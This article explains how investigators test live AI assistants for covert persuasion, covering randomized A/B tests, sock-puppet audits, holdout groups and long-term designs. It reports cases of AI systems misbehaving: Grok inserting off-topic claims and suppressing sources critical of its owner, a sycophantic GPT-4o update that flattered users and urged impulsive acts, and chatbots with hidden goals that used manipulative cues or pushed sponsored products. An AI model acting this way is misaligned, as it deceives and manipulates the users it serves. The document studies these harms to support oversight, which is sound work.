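# Randomized and Sock-Puppet Tests for Persuasion in Live AI Systems

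## What a persuasion test of a live assistant has to measure

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. The company that operates an assistant can change how it answers at any time for every user at once, and some of those changes may alter what users believe. A persuasion test looks for such effects by comparing two *model variants*, which are versions of the assistant that differ in their weights (the numbers that training sets), system prompt, tools or features. The test estimates the *persuasion effect*, which is the difference in people's attitudes that one variant causes compared with the other. People worry most about *covert persuasion*, where the operator does not disclose its intent to persuade and does not mean users to notice.

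Investigators have two main methods. In a randomized test, they give different users different variants of the assistant and later ask all the users what they believe. In a sock-puppet audit, they send synthetic users to the assistant and examine its answers.

### One line in a system prompt

An operator who wants people to think worse of rent control could add one line to the system prompt telling the model to give more weight to research on shortages when housing comes up. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and users normally do not see it. The assistant would be as polite as before, and each sentence it writes might be true. But a user who asks why rents are high would get three reasons to dislike rent control and one to like it, whereas before the change the reasons were balanced. The user would have no other answer to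 compare this one with. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that several parties can edit a system prompt at any time, and that users see neither the edits nor their effects.

A conspicuous version of this happened in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies on the social network X about baseball, animals and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a report of a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate and got a paragraph about attacks on white farmers that did not mention baseball. On May 15 xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on. The problem could be found without statistics because the answers did not fit the questions.

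An edit from three months earlier was much harder to see, because it instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an answer that leaves out a name looks like any other answer. Czopek reports that X users found the instruction in the "thought process" they had asked Grok to display. The discovery was lucky, since it took a curious user and a model that repeats its instructions when it shows its reasoning.

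A more dependable way is to ask the same questions with and without the suspect line of the prompt. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, did this for X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok writes short notes of context for other people's posts. They ran 78 posts on abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, through X's published prompt five times each and classified the 1,170 resulting claims. Grok's claims supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice posts, by 24 percentage points (95% interval: 9 to 38). The researchers then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. When they removed the one that asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", which does not mention abortion, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

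Many operators keep their prompts secret, but an outsider can still ask an assistant the same questions every month and check whether the answers have changed more than random variation would explain. Kröger and Barkett (2025) simulated this monitoring in *Don't Change My View* by comparing batches of answers under altered and unaltered prompts. In the trial built around a real Grok 4 system prompt, their test flagged all 37 altered cases and none of the 13 unaltered ones. The test could presumably flag a change of tone as readily as a change of politics, so someone still has to read the answers to see what changed.

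The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a similar test, in which reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the successive system prompts that xAI had used in 2025. Under the July 11 prompt, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. The answers on abortion still leaned left, the opposite of what Tsirtsis and colleagues found in the "Explain this post" feature with a later model. A slant can be specific to one feature, prompt and way of asking, so an investigator who tests a different one may miss it.

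### What the assistant says, how many users meet it, and how far it moves them

All of this evidence concerns text. None of these three studies surveyed readers about their beliefs afterwards. Estimating how a slanted answer affects public opinion also requires knowing how many users see it and how much it changes their views.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea from political science that voters have to *receive* a message before they can *accept* it. They criticize research on AI persuasion for having concentrated almost entirely on acceptance. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show the persuasive message to everyone in the treatment group, so exposure is guaranteed.

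Outside such experiments, exposure can be very low. *Asking Grok* (2026) covers 169,137 exchanges in which X users called on Grok in public, and the median reply got 44 impressions. A private assistant reaches only its user, and it can persuade only when that user raises the subject or gives it an opening. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with a chatbot instructed to slip in arguments about a universal basic income. The chatbot raised the topic in about 3.4% of conversations.

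One also cannot judge from the text alone how far it will move people, so counting manipulative cues is a poor substitute for asking people what they think. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants, many of whom talked with a model that had a hidden goal of persuading them to choose one option. In one condition, the prompt also told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the public policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies in that condition contained at least one such cue, against 8.8% when the model had the goal but no instruction to use the cues. Both versions shifted beliefs more than a set of static information cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the health studies, however, the version with the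 extra instruction did flip more people's preferences.

A sock-puppet audit can measure in great detail what the assistant says, including on topics that few real users raise, but it cannot measure persuasion because synthetic users have no opinions or votes to change. A randomized test measures the combined effect of slant, exposure and persuasiveness, because the investigators survey everyone they assigned to a variant, including users who never raised the topic. If the test finds no effect, the variant's answers may have had no slant, few users may have asked about the topic, or many may have asked without being persuaded.

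### Random assignment

User complaints and surveys taken before and after a change are easier for operators to collect than either method's results, but neither shows how much the assistant changed what people think. The number of complaints reveals little about the size of an effect, because people can be influenced without noticing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that favored sponsored titles and had instructions to hide this. Of the chatbot's users, 40.7% picked a sponsored book, against 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, and only 14.6% of the chatbot's users reported noticing any bias. Noticing may not help much either. In the experiments of *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*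 (2024), recognizing a model's political bias did not reduce its influence. Some complaints will also come from people who disliked an accurate answer. Before-and-after surveys can't separate the assistant's effect from that of other events. When Grok was inserting its remarks about South Africa, Musk and Trump were promoting the same claim, and the United States was admitting white Afrikaners as refugees. If more Grok users had believed the claim in June than in April, nobody could have said how much of the rise came from Grok. Comparing them with people who use other chatbots would not settle it, since people choose their chatbot partly for its politics.

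Random assignment deals with these rival explanations by letting chance decide which users get the new variant and which stay on the old one as the *control group*. Both groups read the same news and have the same mix of ages, habits and party loyalties, apart from chance differences whose likely size statisticians can calculate. If the groups' attitudes later differ by more than chance would explain, the variant is the cause.

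A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Take 2,000 users, 1,000 on each variant, who later rate a policy from 0 to 100. The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how much people differ on the outcome. Here it is 25 points, so a rating 25 points above or below the average is nothing unusual. On the new variant, 200 of the 1,000 users happen to ask about the policy, meet a slanted answer and end up 5 points higher than they otherwise would have. The other 800 do not move. Averaged over all 1,000, the shift is 1 point:

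$$\frac{200 \times 5 + 800 \times 0}{1000} = 1$$

This is the *intent-to-treat effect*, the average effect of being assigned to a variant, whether or not the user encountered the persuasive content. Researchers usually divide it by the standard deviation (SD) to compare studies that use different scales. Here that gives 1/25, or 0.04 SD.

The same 1-point average would appear if 20 users had moved by 50 points each or if all 1,000 had moved by 1 point, so the average alone does not distinguish these cases. Comparing only the 200 exposed users with the control group would lose the protection of random assignment, because people who ask about a policy differ from people who don't.

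Chance alone will also make the two averages differ a little. The *standard error* (SE) is the typical size of this sampling error in an estimate, and in the example it is $\sqrt{25^2/1000 + 25^2/1000} \approx 1.1$ points. Even if the survey returned exactly the true 1-point difference, the usual 95% confidence interval, about two SEs either way, would run from roughly −1.2 to 3.2, which includes zero. The investigators would need around ten times as many users to detect so small a shift reliably.

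### Synthetic users and the testing of landlords

Sock-puppet audits descend from tests for racial discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to find out whether landlords treated applicants differently by race. An audit study uses applicants who match in every relevant way except the trait being tested. Later researchers mailed employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and counted the replies.

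Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed turning this method on internet platforms. One of their cases was SABRE, an airline reservation system that American Airlines owned and adjusted to favor its own flights. Travel agents caught on because the flight at the top of the screen was often longer and more expensive than the alternatives, which makes SABRE a relative of the Grok episode: the bias was clumsy enough to see. For subtler bias, Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs:

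- a code audit, in which researchers read the algorithm itself;
- a noninvasive user audit, in which they ask ordinary users what they did and saw;
- a scraping audit, in which a script sends the platform repeated queries;
- a sock-puppet audit, in which programs impersonate users;
- a crowdsourced audit, in which hired people act as the testers.

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading code would reveal much, since a complex algorithm's behavior depends on the data it processes. That objection is even stronger for a language model, whose weights are billions of numbers. They also distrusted users' own reports, because memory is unreliable and people slant their answers. Sock puppets gave researchers the most control, but the false accounts created legal risks, so Sandvig and colleagues preferred to hire people as testers.

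The sock puppets of 2014 followed scripts. Newer ones run on language models, and each has a *persona*, a fixed description of the views, traits and manner that governs a synthetic user. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, wrote 14 personas from census and survey data, gave each one to 80 accounts on X, and let a model decide post by post what each account would like or follow. Within a persona, they randomly varied one attribute visible to the platform, such as the account's stated age, and kept the instructions governing its behavior the same, as in a matched-applicant test. A sock-puppet audit can therefore be a proper experiment and can support a causal claim, but that claim is about how the platform treats an account that looks older, not about human beliefs.

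### Persuasion, manipulation and fault

Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion broadly, as any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behavior. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome, so an attempt to manipulate someone is wrong even when it fails. A randomized test that finds no change in attitudes therefore cannot rule out that the assistant tried to manipulate people.

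A test can measure a shift in opinion even when the assistant has done nothing wrong. A user who likes a program less after learning that it costs twice what he thought has changed his mind for a good reason. *DeliberationBench* (2026) builds on this point by comparing the belief changes that follow conversations with language models against those in deliberative polls, where citizens study an issue and discuss it before they answer. A model can also slant text without anyone wanting it to. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told nine language models to draft or polish people's posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning, the models still pushed the texts in consistent directions, for example toward gun control and against atheism.

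The imagined line about rent control is a harder case. Every sentence it produces may be true, but the operator has hidden the aim and arranged the evidence to lead to one conclusion. This looks like manipulation if honest influence is defined to require transparency, yet its effect in a survey could be identical to that of a fair answer containing new facts.

A persuasion effect also needs cautious interpretation because it is defined as a difference between two variants. Suppose users of an updated assistant end up more favorable to rent control than users of the old one. The update may have introduced a slant in favor of rent control or removed a slant against it. The estimate would be the same either way, so to tell the two apart, an investigator has to read what both variants said and check it against the evidence on rent control.

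## Serving different model variants to users at random

Software companies routinely run *A/B tests*, which are randomized comparisons of two versions of a product, so an operator would already have most of the tools to test whether the rent-control line changes minds. The test would also need a survey, since logs of clicks and ratings do not record what users believe, and more care about exactly what is randomized.

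### From assignment to comparison

Investigators first choose a unit to randomize, such as a message, a conversation, a user or a household. If they choose the user, the software must put each user in one *arm* (one of the groups under comparison) and keep them there across every login, device and conversation. One way is to calculate the arm from the user's ID and the experiment's ID, so that the same person always gets the same result. Airbnb does this in some of its ranking tests, according to *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025).

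Next, the operator serves the variants, which should differ only in the rent-control line. The investigators also have to check that the line changed the model's behavior, because models do not follow all their instructions. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, coded all 17,930 turns from a randomized trial in which people reflected on their careers either with a GPT-4o agent or in a written journal. The agent kept to its limit on reply length, but it praised participants in half of its turns despite an instruction not to flatter. Its prompt also asked for gentle challenge, but it almost never challenged participants, so the trial did not test a gently challenging agent.

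The operator also logs exposure, for example by running a classifier over the conversations in both arms to flag those about rents. The operator needs the control arm's log to see how many users raise the subject without encouragement. Only a user's opening question is safe to compare across arms, because a variant that keeps mentioning housing will get more questions about housing later in the conversation.

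Participants answer the same attitude questions before assignment and again some weeks later, ideally mixed with questions on other subjects so that they don't guess the purpose. The second survey has to include people who have stopped using the assistant. If supporters of rent control find the slanted version irritating and leave, a survey of the remaining users would show more opposition to rent control in that arm even if nobody had changed their mind. For the same reason, the analysis estimates the intent-to-treat effect by comparing everyone according to the arm they were originally assigned to, including those who left.

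Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a study that randomly assigns some people, including a therapist and an internet troll, to an uncivil chatbot. The therapist soon calms the chatbot down, while the troll insults it and the exchange escalates. Random assignment identifies the effect of getting the uncivil chatbot but not the effect of having an uncivil conversation, because people's traits partly determine whether they end up in one and may also affect their survey answers. The effect of getting the chatbot is enough for an operator deciding whether to change a prompt, since the operator controls the prompt and not the conversation. A researcher who wants to know which arguments persuade people needs further assumptions or another design.

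### Why messages are the wrong unit for beliefs

Companies often randomize units smaller than a user, such as searches or conversations, because this gives them more units. For some comparisons, Airbnb flips a coin at every search to decide which of two ranking algorithms goes first, and its engineers found no *carryover*, the influence of one experiment on the next. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes tests that assigned a variant of a software-writing agent to each new conversation, so one user could get several variants. The outcome was the user's rating of the work from 1 to 5. These smaller units suit outcomes that belong to a single search or piece of work, but a person's beliefs persist from one conversation to the next.

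Suppose that each slanted answer lowers a user's rating of rent control by 0.2 points, that the effect lasts, and that every user gets 20 answers about rents during the test. If the operator assigns each user to one variant for the whole test, one group gets 20 slanted answers and the other gets none, so their average ratings end up 4 points apart. If the operator picks a variant at random for each answer, every user gets about 10 slanted answers and ends up about 2 points lower, which leaves no unexposed group for comparison. If investigators asked for a rating after every answer, the ratings that follow slanted answers would differ from those that follow plain ones by only 0.2 points, a twentieth of the 4-point effect, because both sets come after the same number of earlier slanted answers on average.

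An analyst could still try to estimate the effect from chance differences between users, since some will happen to get 13 slanted answers and others 7. The precision of that estimate depends on the variance in the number of slanted answers per user, which is $20^2/4 = 100$ when the operator assigns whole users to 0 or 20 slanted answers but only $20/4 = 5$ when it flips a coin for each answer. The message-level test would therefore need about 20 times as many users to estimate the same effect equally well. It would also have to assume that a slanted answer doesn't change the next plain one, which is doubtful within a conversation because the model's input includes its earlier replies.

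Memory extends this problem across conversations. Some assistants keep notes about a user and draw on them later, so if an operator randomizes conversations, notes from a slanted conversation may shape a later plain one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that memory sometimes worsened ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users or agree with them without good grounds (*sycophancy*), though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. If the operator randomizes users instead, each user's notes stay within one arm and become part of what the test measures. The notes can still outlast the test and affect the next one.

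Even user-level assignment assumes that one account is one person. A couple who share an account both get its variant, but the survey may reach only one of them. Two people with separate accounts can be in different arms and talk about rents over dinner, and someone with both a work account and a home account can be in both arms. Such leaks between arms shrink the estimate. If control users got a fifth of the full dose through other people's accounts, their scores would drop by 0.8 points, and the measured gap would fall from 4 points to 3.2. Randomizing by household prevents some of this, but it leaves fewer independent units and requires the operator to know who lives with whom.

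Participants' use of other assistants also blurs the comparison. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), people who suspected ChatGPT of flattering them gave the same prompts to Claude or Gemini, or checked its answers against Google and books. Researchers can ask participants to use only the assistant being tested. *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of a browser extension that displays ChatGPT's environmental cost, set a similar rule by telling people to use ChatGPT only in Chrome, with the extension on, for seven days. A persuasion test may do better without such a rule. If people ordinarily consult several assistants, the diluted effect is the variant's effect in ordinary use. Leakage between the arms, by contrast, hides an effect that would appear if everyone got the new variant.

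### Choosing what to compare

Nobody knows how to certify a model variant as neutral, which makes it hard to test a suspect variant by comparing it with a neutral one. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure political topics with a liberal, a conservative or a neutral version of GPT-3.5. The neutral version appeared neutral on a standard political questionnaire, where it declined to take a stance on 76% of the items, against 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one. Yet on topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, it moved members of both parties in the liberal direction. The liberal version therefore seemed to have no effect on those topics, because the researchers were comparing it with a model that moved people in the same direction.

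Comparing the two slanted versions with each other avoids the problem. The table gives Fisher and colleagues' reported coefficients in log odds. A coefficient of 0 means no difference, and 1 means the odds of a more conservative shift are about 2.7 times as high. The last column subtracts the first from the second.

| Topic and participants | Liberal vs. neutral | Conservative vs. neutral | Conservative vs. liberal |
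|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative-backed topic, Democrats | −0.85 | 0.98 | 1.83 |
| Conservative-backed topic, Republicans | −0.79 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Liberal-backed topic, Democrats | 0.01 | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| Liberal-backed topic, Republicans | 0.20 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

Effects measured against the neutral version range from zero to 1.44, depending on where that version stood, while the gap between the slanted versions is sizable in all four rows. Arms with *mirror-image instructions*, which tell the model to favor a policy in one arm and oppose it in the other, therefore need no neutral reference point. The gap shows how far the assistant could move people if someone slanted it, but not which arm moved them or whether the version now in use leans either way.

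For an operator about to release an update, the useful comparison is between the old variant and the new one, since the operator is choosing between them. But this comparison can't detect a slant that both variants share. A model's default behavior can already be far from neutral. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the baseline version of a model validated users in 78% of its responses, compared with 50% for a version built to be objective. An operator could also approve a long series of small updates that add up to a large shift without any single test detecting it, which is one reason to keep a long-run comparison group.

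Tests for flattery need different arms, because the model's slant depends on the user's views. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that supports the user's views with one that gives several perspectives without taking sides, and two of its studies add an AI that questions the user. With only the agreeing and challenging versions, a difference could come from the agreement or from the challenge. The arm that gives several perspectives helps separate the two, but it shouldn't be treated as having no effect of its own.

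### Effects that cancel

*Pandering* means adjusting answers toward the views that a user appears to hold. An assistant that does it can move many people without moving the average. Take an invented test with 500 supporters and 500 opponents of rent control in each arm, where the new variant tells each group what it wants to hear. Ratings at the end, from 0 to 100, might look like this:

| Users | Old variant | New variant | Change | Change toward the side argued |
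|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 70 | 73 | +3 | +3 |
| Opponents | 30 | 27 | −3 | +3 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 0 | +3 |

The plain average shows no effect, although every group has moved. The assistant argued against rent control when it talked to opponents, so the last column reverses the sign for them, and the effect reappears. Investigators should set each user's sign from the survey taken before assignment. Users on the old variant then have a sign too, and nothing that happens during the test can change anyone's sign.

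If supporters move by $a$ points and opponents by $b$, both measured upward, two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{common push} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{pandering} = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

A *common push* is a slant in the same direction for everyone. With $a = 5$ and $b = -1$, the common push is 2 points and the effect of pandering is 3. The plain average alone will miss pandering, and the signed average alone will miss a common push, so it makes sense to plan from the start to report both.

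However, the survey cannot show why the groups moved apart. An assistant that praised rent control to everyone might win over the policy's supporters and provoke its opponents, producing the same ratings as in the table. Only the conversations would show that the assistant had argued the same side to both groups, in which case reversing the sign for opponents would be a mistake.

### What OpenAI's tests recorded in April 2025

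An update that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic passed a randomized test at OpenAI before its launch. The update made GPT-4o, then the default model, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. In the test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers and their patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users of the winning candidate were also more likely to come back every day.

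Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company had no launch evaluation for sycophancy to weigh against the favorable numbers, so it went ahead. It completed the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

Nothing suggests that the randomization failed. People in the test probably did prefer the new version, and a larger sample would have shown the same preference more precisely. But the update's training had included a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the user approval it had trained the model to win. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The episode also shows that comparing a model with the previous version can miss a flaw they share. OpenAI went back to its March model, but Sam Altman,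 its chief executive, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those included the March model.

Two model variants can score the same on one direct measure of sycophancy and differ on another. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compares a softly sycophantic version of a model with a more blatant one. Both versions validated users in 94% of responses. But when the researchers described the same conflict from each party's side, the soft version cleared both parties of blame in 41% of cases and the blatant one in 63%.

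In May 2025 OpenAI committed to treating behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good, and to adding an optional "alpha" phase for users willing to give feedback before release. By August it was measuring sycophancy in its live tests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. In October OpenAI added evaluations for unhealthy emotional dependence and for mental health.

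Live and simulated results do not always agree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, describes long conversations with simulated users designed to be difficult. On self-harm, 90.1% of the new model's replies complied with policy, down from 96.7% for its predecessor, but the live experiment found no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity. Some of the disparity is expected, because few real users behave like the simulated ones and a live test can easily miss a rare failure.

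These live measures all score what the assistant writes. They would catch a flattering variant much sooner than thumbs-up ratings did. OpenAI would still have to ask users about rent control to learn whether a variant had changed anyone's opinion of it.

### Who can run such a test

The provider is in the best position to run these experiments because it can change the weights, the system prompt or the memory on every device, and it holds the logs. It also decides what to test and whether to publish. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that social media companies constantly run large experiments, seldom disclose them, and only occasionally let selected academics take part. Chatbot companies have similar power to run experiments and similar reasons not to disclose them.

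Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran in partnership with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers expected ChatGPT's humanlike voice to affect users' well-being, but it made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst outcomes. However, the study did not assign heavy use at random, so unhappy people may simply have talked to ChatGPT more.

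Researchers can instead build their own chat platform, as Velez and colleagues did for their field experiment. They then control the prompt and the logs and don't need a company's permission. However, participants are no longer using their usual assistant, with its accumulated memory and the trust or wariness they have developed toward it. People may also ask different questions of a chatbot they are paid to use than of one they turn to with a real problem, such as a rent increase.

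### Changing the page in the user's browser

Outsiders can also change what appears on a participant's screen without touching the company's servers. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; study published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with X during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model there scored each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. The server then returned the feed in a new order.

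The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. One moved hostile posts down the feed, and the other added more of them. The added posts came from other participants' feeds because the researchers didn't have access to all of X's posts. Control participants installed the same extension and had the same delay of about three seconds, but saw their feeds in the original order. The treatment ran for seven days, after three days with no changes. Of the 1,662 people who qualified, 1,256 finished.

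Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 points warmer than their controls (95% interval: 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). Each interval only just excludes zero. But the two experiments tested opposite changes, and the difference between their effects is 4.6 points, with an interval of roughly 1.6 to 7.6 if they are treated as independent. The researchers equate each effect with about three years of change in American partisan feeling. They took the last survey a day after the treatment ended, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

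Neither experiment significantly changed how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and reshared posts. An ordinary A/B test of engagement would therefore have shown no significant difference between the feeds. Most participants (74%) also said the extension had not affected their experience.

Working independently of the platform limited the experiment. The extension worked only on desktop versions of Chrome and Edge, so the researchers had to ask people to use X in the browser, and it could not reorder what they read on their phones. On one recruitment service, 4,293 people started the screening task and 1,753 installed the extension and opened X. The researchers also excluded participants who had loaded their feed fewer than ten times, so the analysis did not compare everyone as originally assigned. This could have biased the results if the new ordering had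 driven people away, but use and dropout did not differ significantly between the arms.

A test of an assistant would have to change the wording people see, which reordering posts does not do. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an extension can change wording on Reddit. It looks up each participant's experimental arm, replaces the text of chosen posts and comments on the page, and stops the participant's votes and replies from reaching the real site. In a check with 219 people, the altered posts seemed about as genuine as real ones, although the test could rule out only differences larger than half a standard deviation.

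The same method works on a chatbot. *Deglaze Me*, a public extension on the Chrome Web Store, intercepts messages on their way to ChatGPT and puts the user's own instructions before each one to make the replies less flattering. A research version could add the rent-control line for a random half of its participants. This would imperfectly copy an operator's edit, because ChatGPT would receive the line as if the user had written it and might store it in memory as the user's preference.

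No published study appears to have randomized altered chatbot replies in this way. *GPTFootprint* placed information beside ChatGPT's answers without changing them. *Join the study*, a consent page for a ten-day University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University project, describes an extension that copies pages from ChatGPT and Gemini but may alter the behavior of Google Search only.

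## Holdout groups and effects that build up over time

Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's X feeds for a week, and companies' own tests are often short too. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that companies tend to decide on launches from short-term results, even though they expect the change to last. To see more of the later effects, an operator can use a *holdout group*, a random group of users kept off a change for months or years while everyone else gets it. The group might stay on an earlier model, or use the current one without memory, personalization or advertising.

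Suppose an operator releases an update every month, and each update lowers users' average rating of rent control by 0.3 points out of 100. A test comparing each update with the previous version would almost certainly miss the difference, which is about 0.01 standard deviations. But after twelve updates, a holdout group that stayed on the original version would rate rent control 3.6 points higher on average than other users. The holdout also captures effects that grow with repeated use of a single version.

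*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) describes a holdout group that Facebook has kept since 2013, a random 0.5% of users who get no ads in their news feeds. Collis and colleagues add in slides on the experiment that these users don't know they are in it, and that platforms keep such groups to measure the cumulative effect of many changes. In 2022 the researchers offered 53,083 people, some with ads and some without, various sums to give up Facebook for a month. The median user without ads wanted $31.95, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04. The difference was not significant, although users with ads spent 9.4% less time on the site. The study measured how much people valued Facebook, not what they believed, but a company could just as easily ask such a group for its views on rent control.

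### Separating lasting beliefs from recent answers

If the groups differ after six months, some users may have settled on a new view of rent control, while others may be repeating an argument they read yesterday and will soon forget. Google's search-ads team had a similar problem, because whether people click on an ad depends both on the ads they see now and on what they have learned to expect from earlier ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) separates the two effects by adding a *post-period*, in which both groups get the same version. Any difference that remains must come from the users' earlier experience. A similar period before the test can show whether the groups start out alike.

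Applied to an assistant, with invented numbers, the timeline might look like this:

| Weeks | Holdout group | Other group | Gap in ratings at the end | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Old version | Old version | 0 | Whether the groups started out alike |
| 3–28 | Old version | Slanted version | −4 | Lasting and passing effects together |
| 29–36 | Old version | Old version | −3 | What is left eight weeks after the slanted answers stop |

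Here three quarters of the shift remains after the slanted answers stop. Both groups need to end on the old version. If the operator instead moved the holdout group to the slanted version, the gap would also shrink because that version would now be persuading the holdout users, and nobody could distinguish this from forgetting. Notes that the assistant saved during the slanted months also complicate the test, since they can remain after the switch.

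A post-period gives no results until the treatment is over. To follow changes as they happen, Hohnhold and colleagues ran a second experiment that gave the new version to a different random set of users (strictly, browser cookies) each day. Each day, these newcomers and the long-term group see the same version, but only the long-term group has seen it before, so the difference between them shows the effect of repeated exposure so far. An assistant's operator could do this with surveys, comparing long-term users of a variant with people who have just started using it.

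In ten of Google's tests, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If $E$ is the final effect and $h$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, then

$$\text{effect after } t \text{ days} = E\left(1 - 2^{-t/h}\right)$$

If an effect builds toward its final size with a half-life of 30 days, a one-week test would capture only 15% of the final effect, and a 90-day test would capture 88%. Google's long-term studies usually ran for about three months. These studies led the company to cut ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although short tests might have suggested that more ads meant more money.

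Nobody has shown that beliefs follow such a curve, and some effects shrink with time. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a test in a Microsoft application with about 300,000 users in each group. A special page announcing new features drew people away from the regular page at first, but the effect was no longer significant by the end of the third week, so a one-week test would have exaggerated the special page's long-term effect.

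Statisticians also try to predict long-term effects so that companies don't have to wait for them. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes a method that combines a new experiment's early results with data from many completed experiments. To predict effects on beliefs this way, an operator would first need many long experiments in which users repeatedly reported their beliefs.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

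Even a long test can miss persuasion that happened before it began. The best evidence for this comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted independently of X. In July 2023, the researchers recruited US users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each one to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user followed. They paid participants to stay on that feed for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who finished the first survey, 4,965 finished the second.

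Before the study, 3,759 of these 4,965 people had been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 1,206 had been using the chronological one. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off. In each case they compared people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. Positive numbers in the table mean a move in the conservative direction.

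| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Index of views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 percentage points | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 percentage points | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 percentage points | +0.2 |

In the table, all the effects of switching on are statistically significant (the interval for the index is 0.04 to 0.21 SD), and none of the effects of switching off are. The comparison for switching off included three times as many people, so a small sample can't explain its null results. Its published p-value of 0.45 implies an interval for the index of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which excludes a return of 0.12 SD in the liberal direction. Neither switch significantly changed people's party identification or their feelings toward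 the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in the accounts that people followed. The algorithm showed conservative posts more often than the chronological feed did, and showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. On the chronological feed, these people would see a share of posts from conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher than people who had stayed on that feed throughout. So after someone turns the algorithm off, they still see some of what it promoted, because they now follow the accounts that post it.

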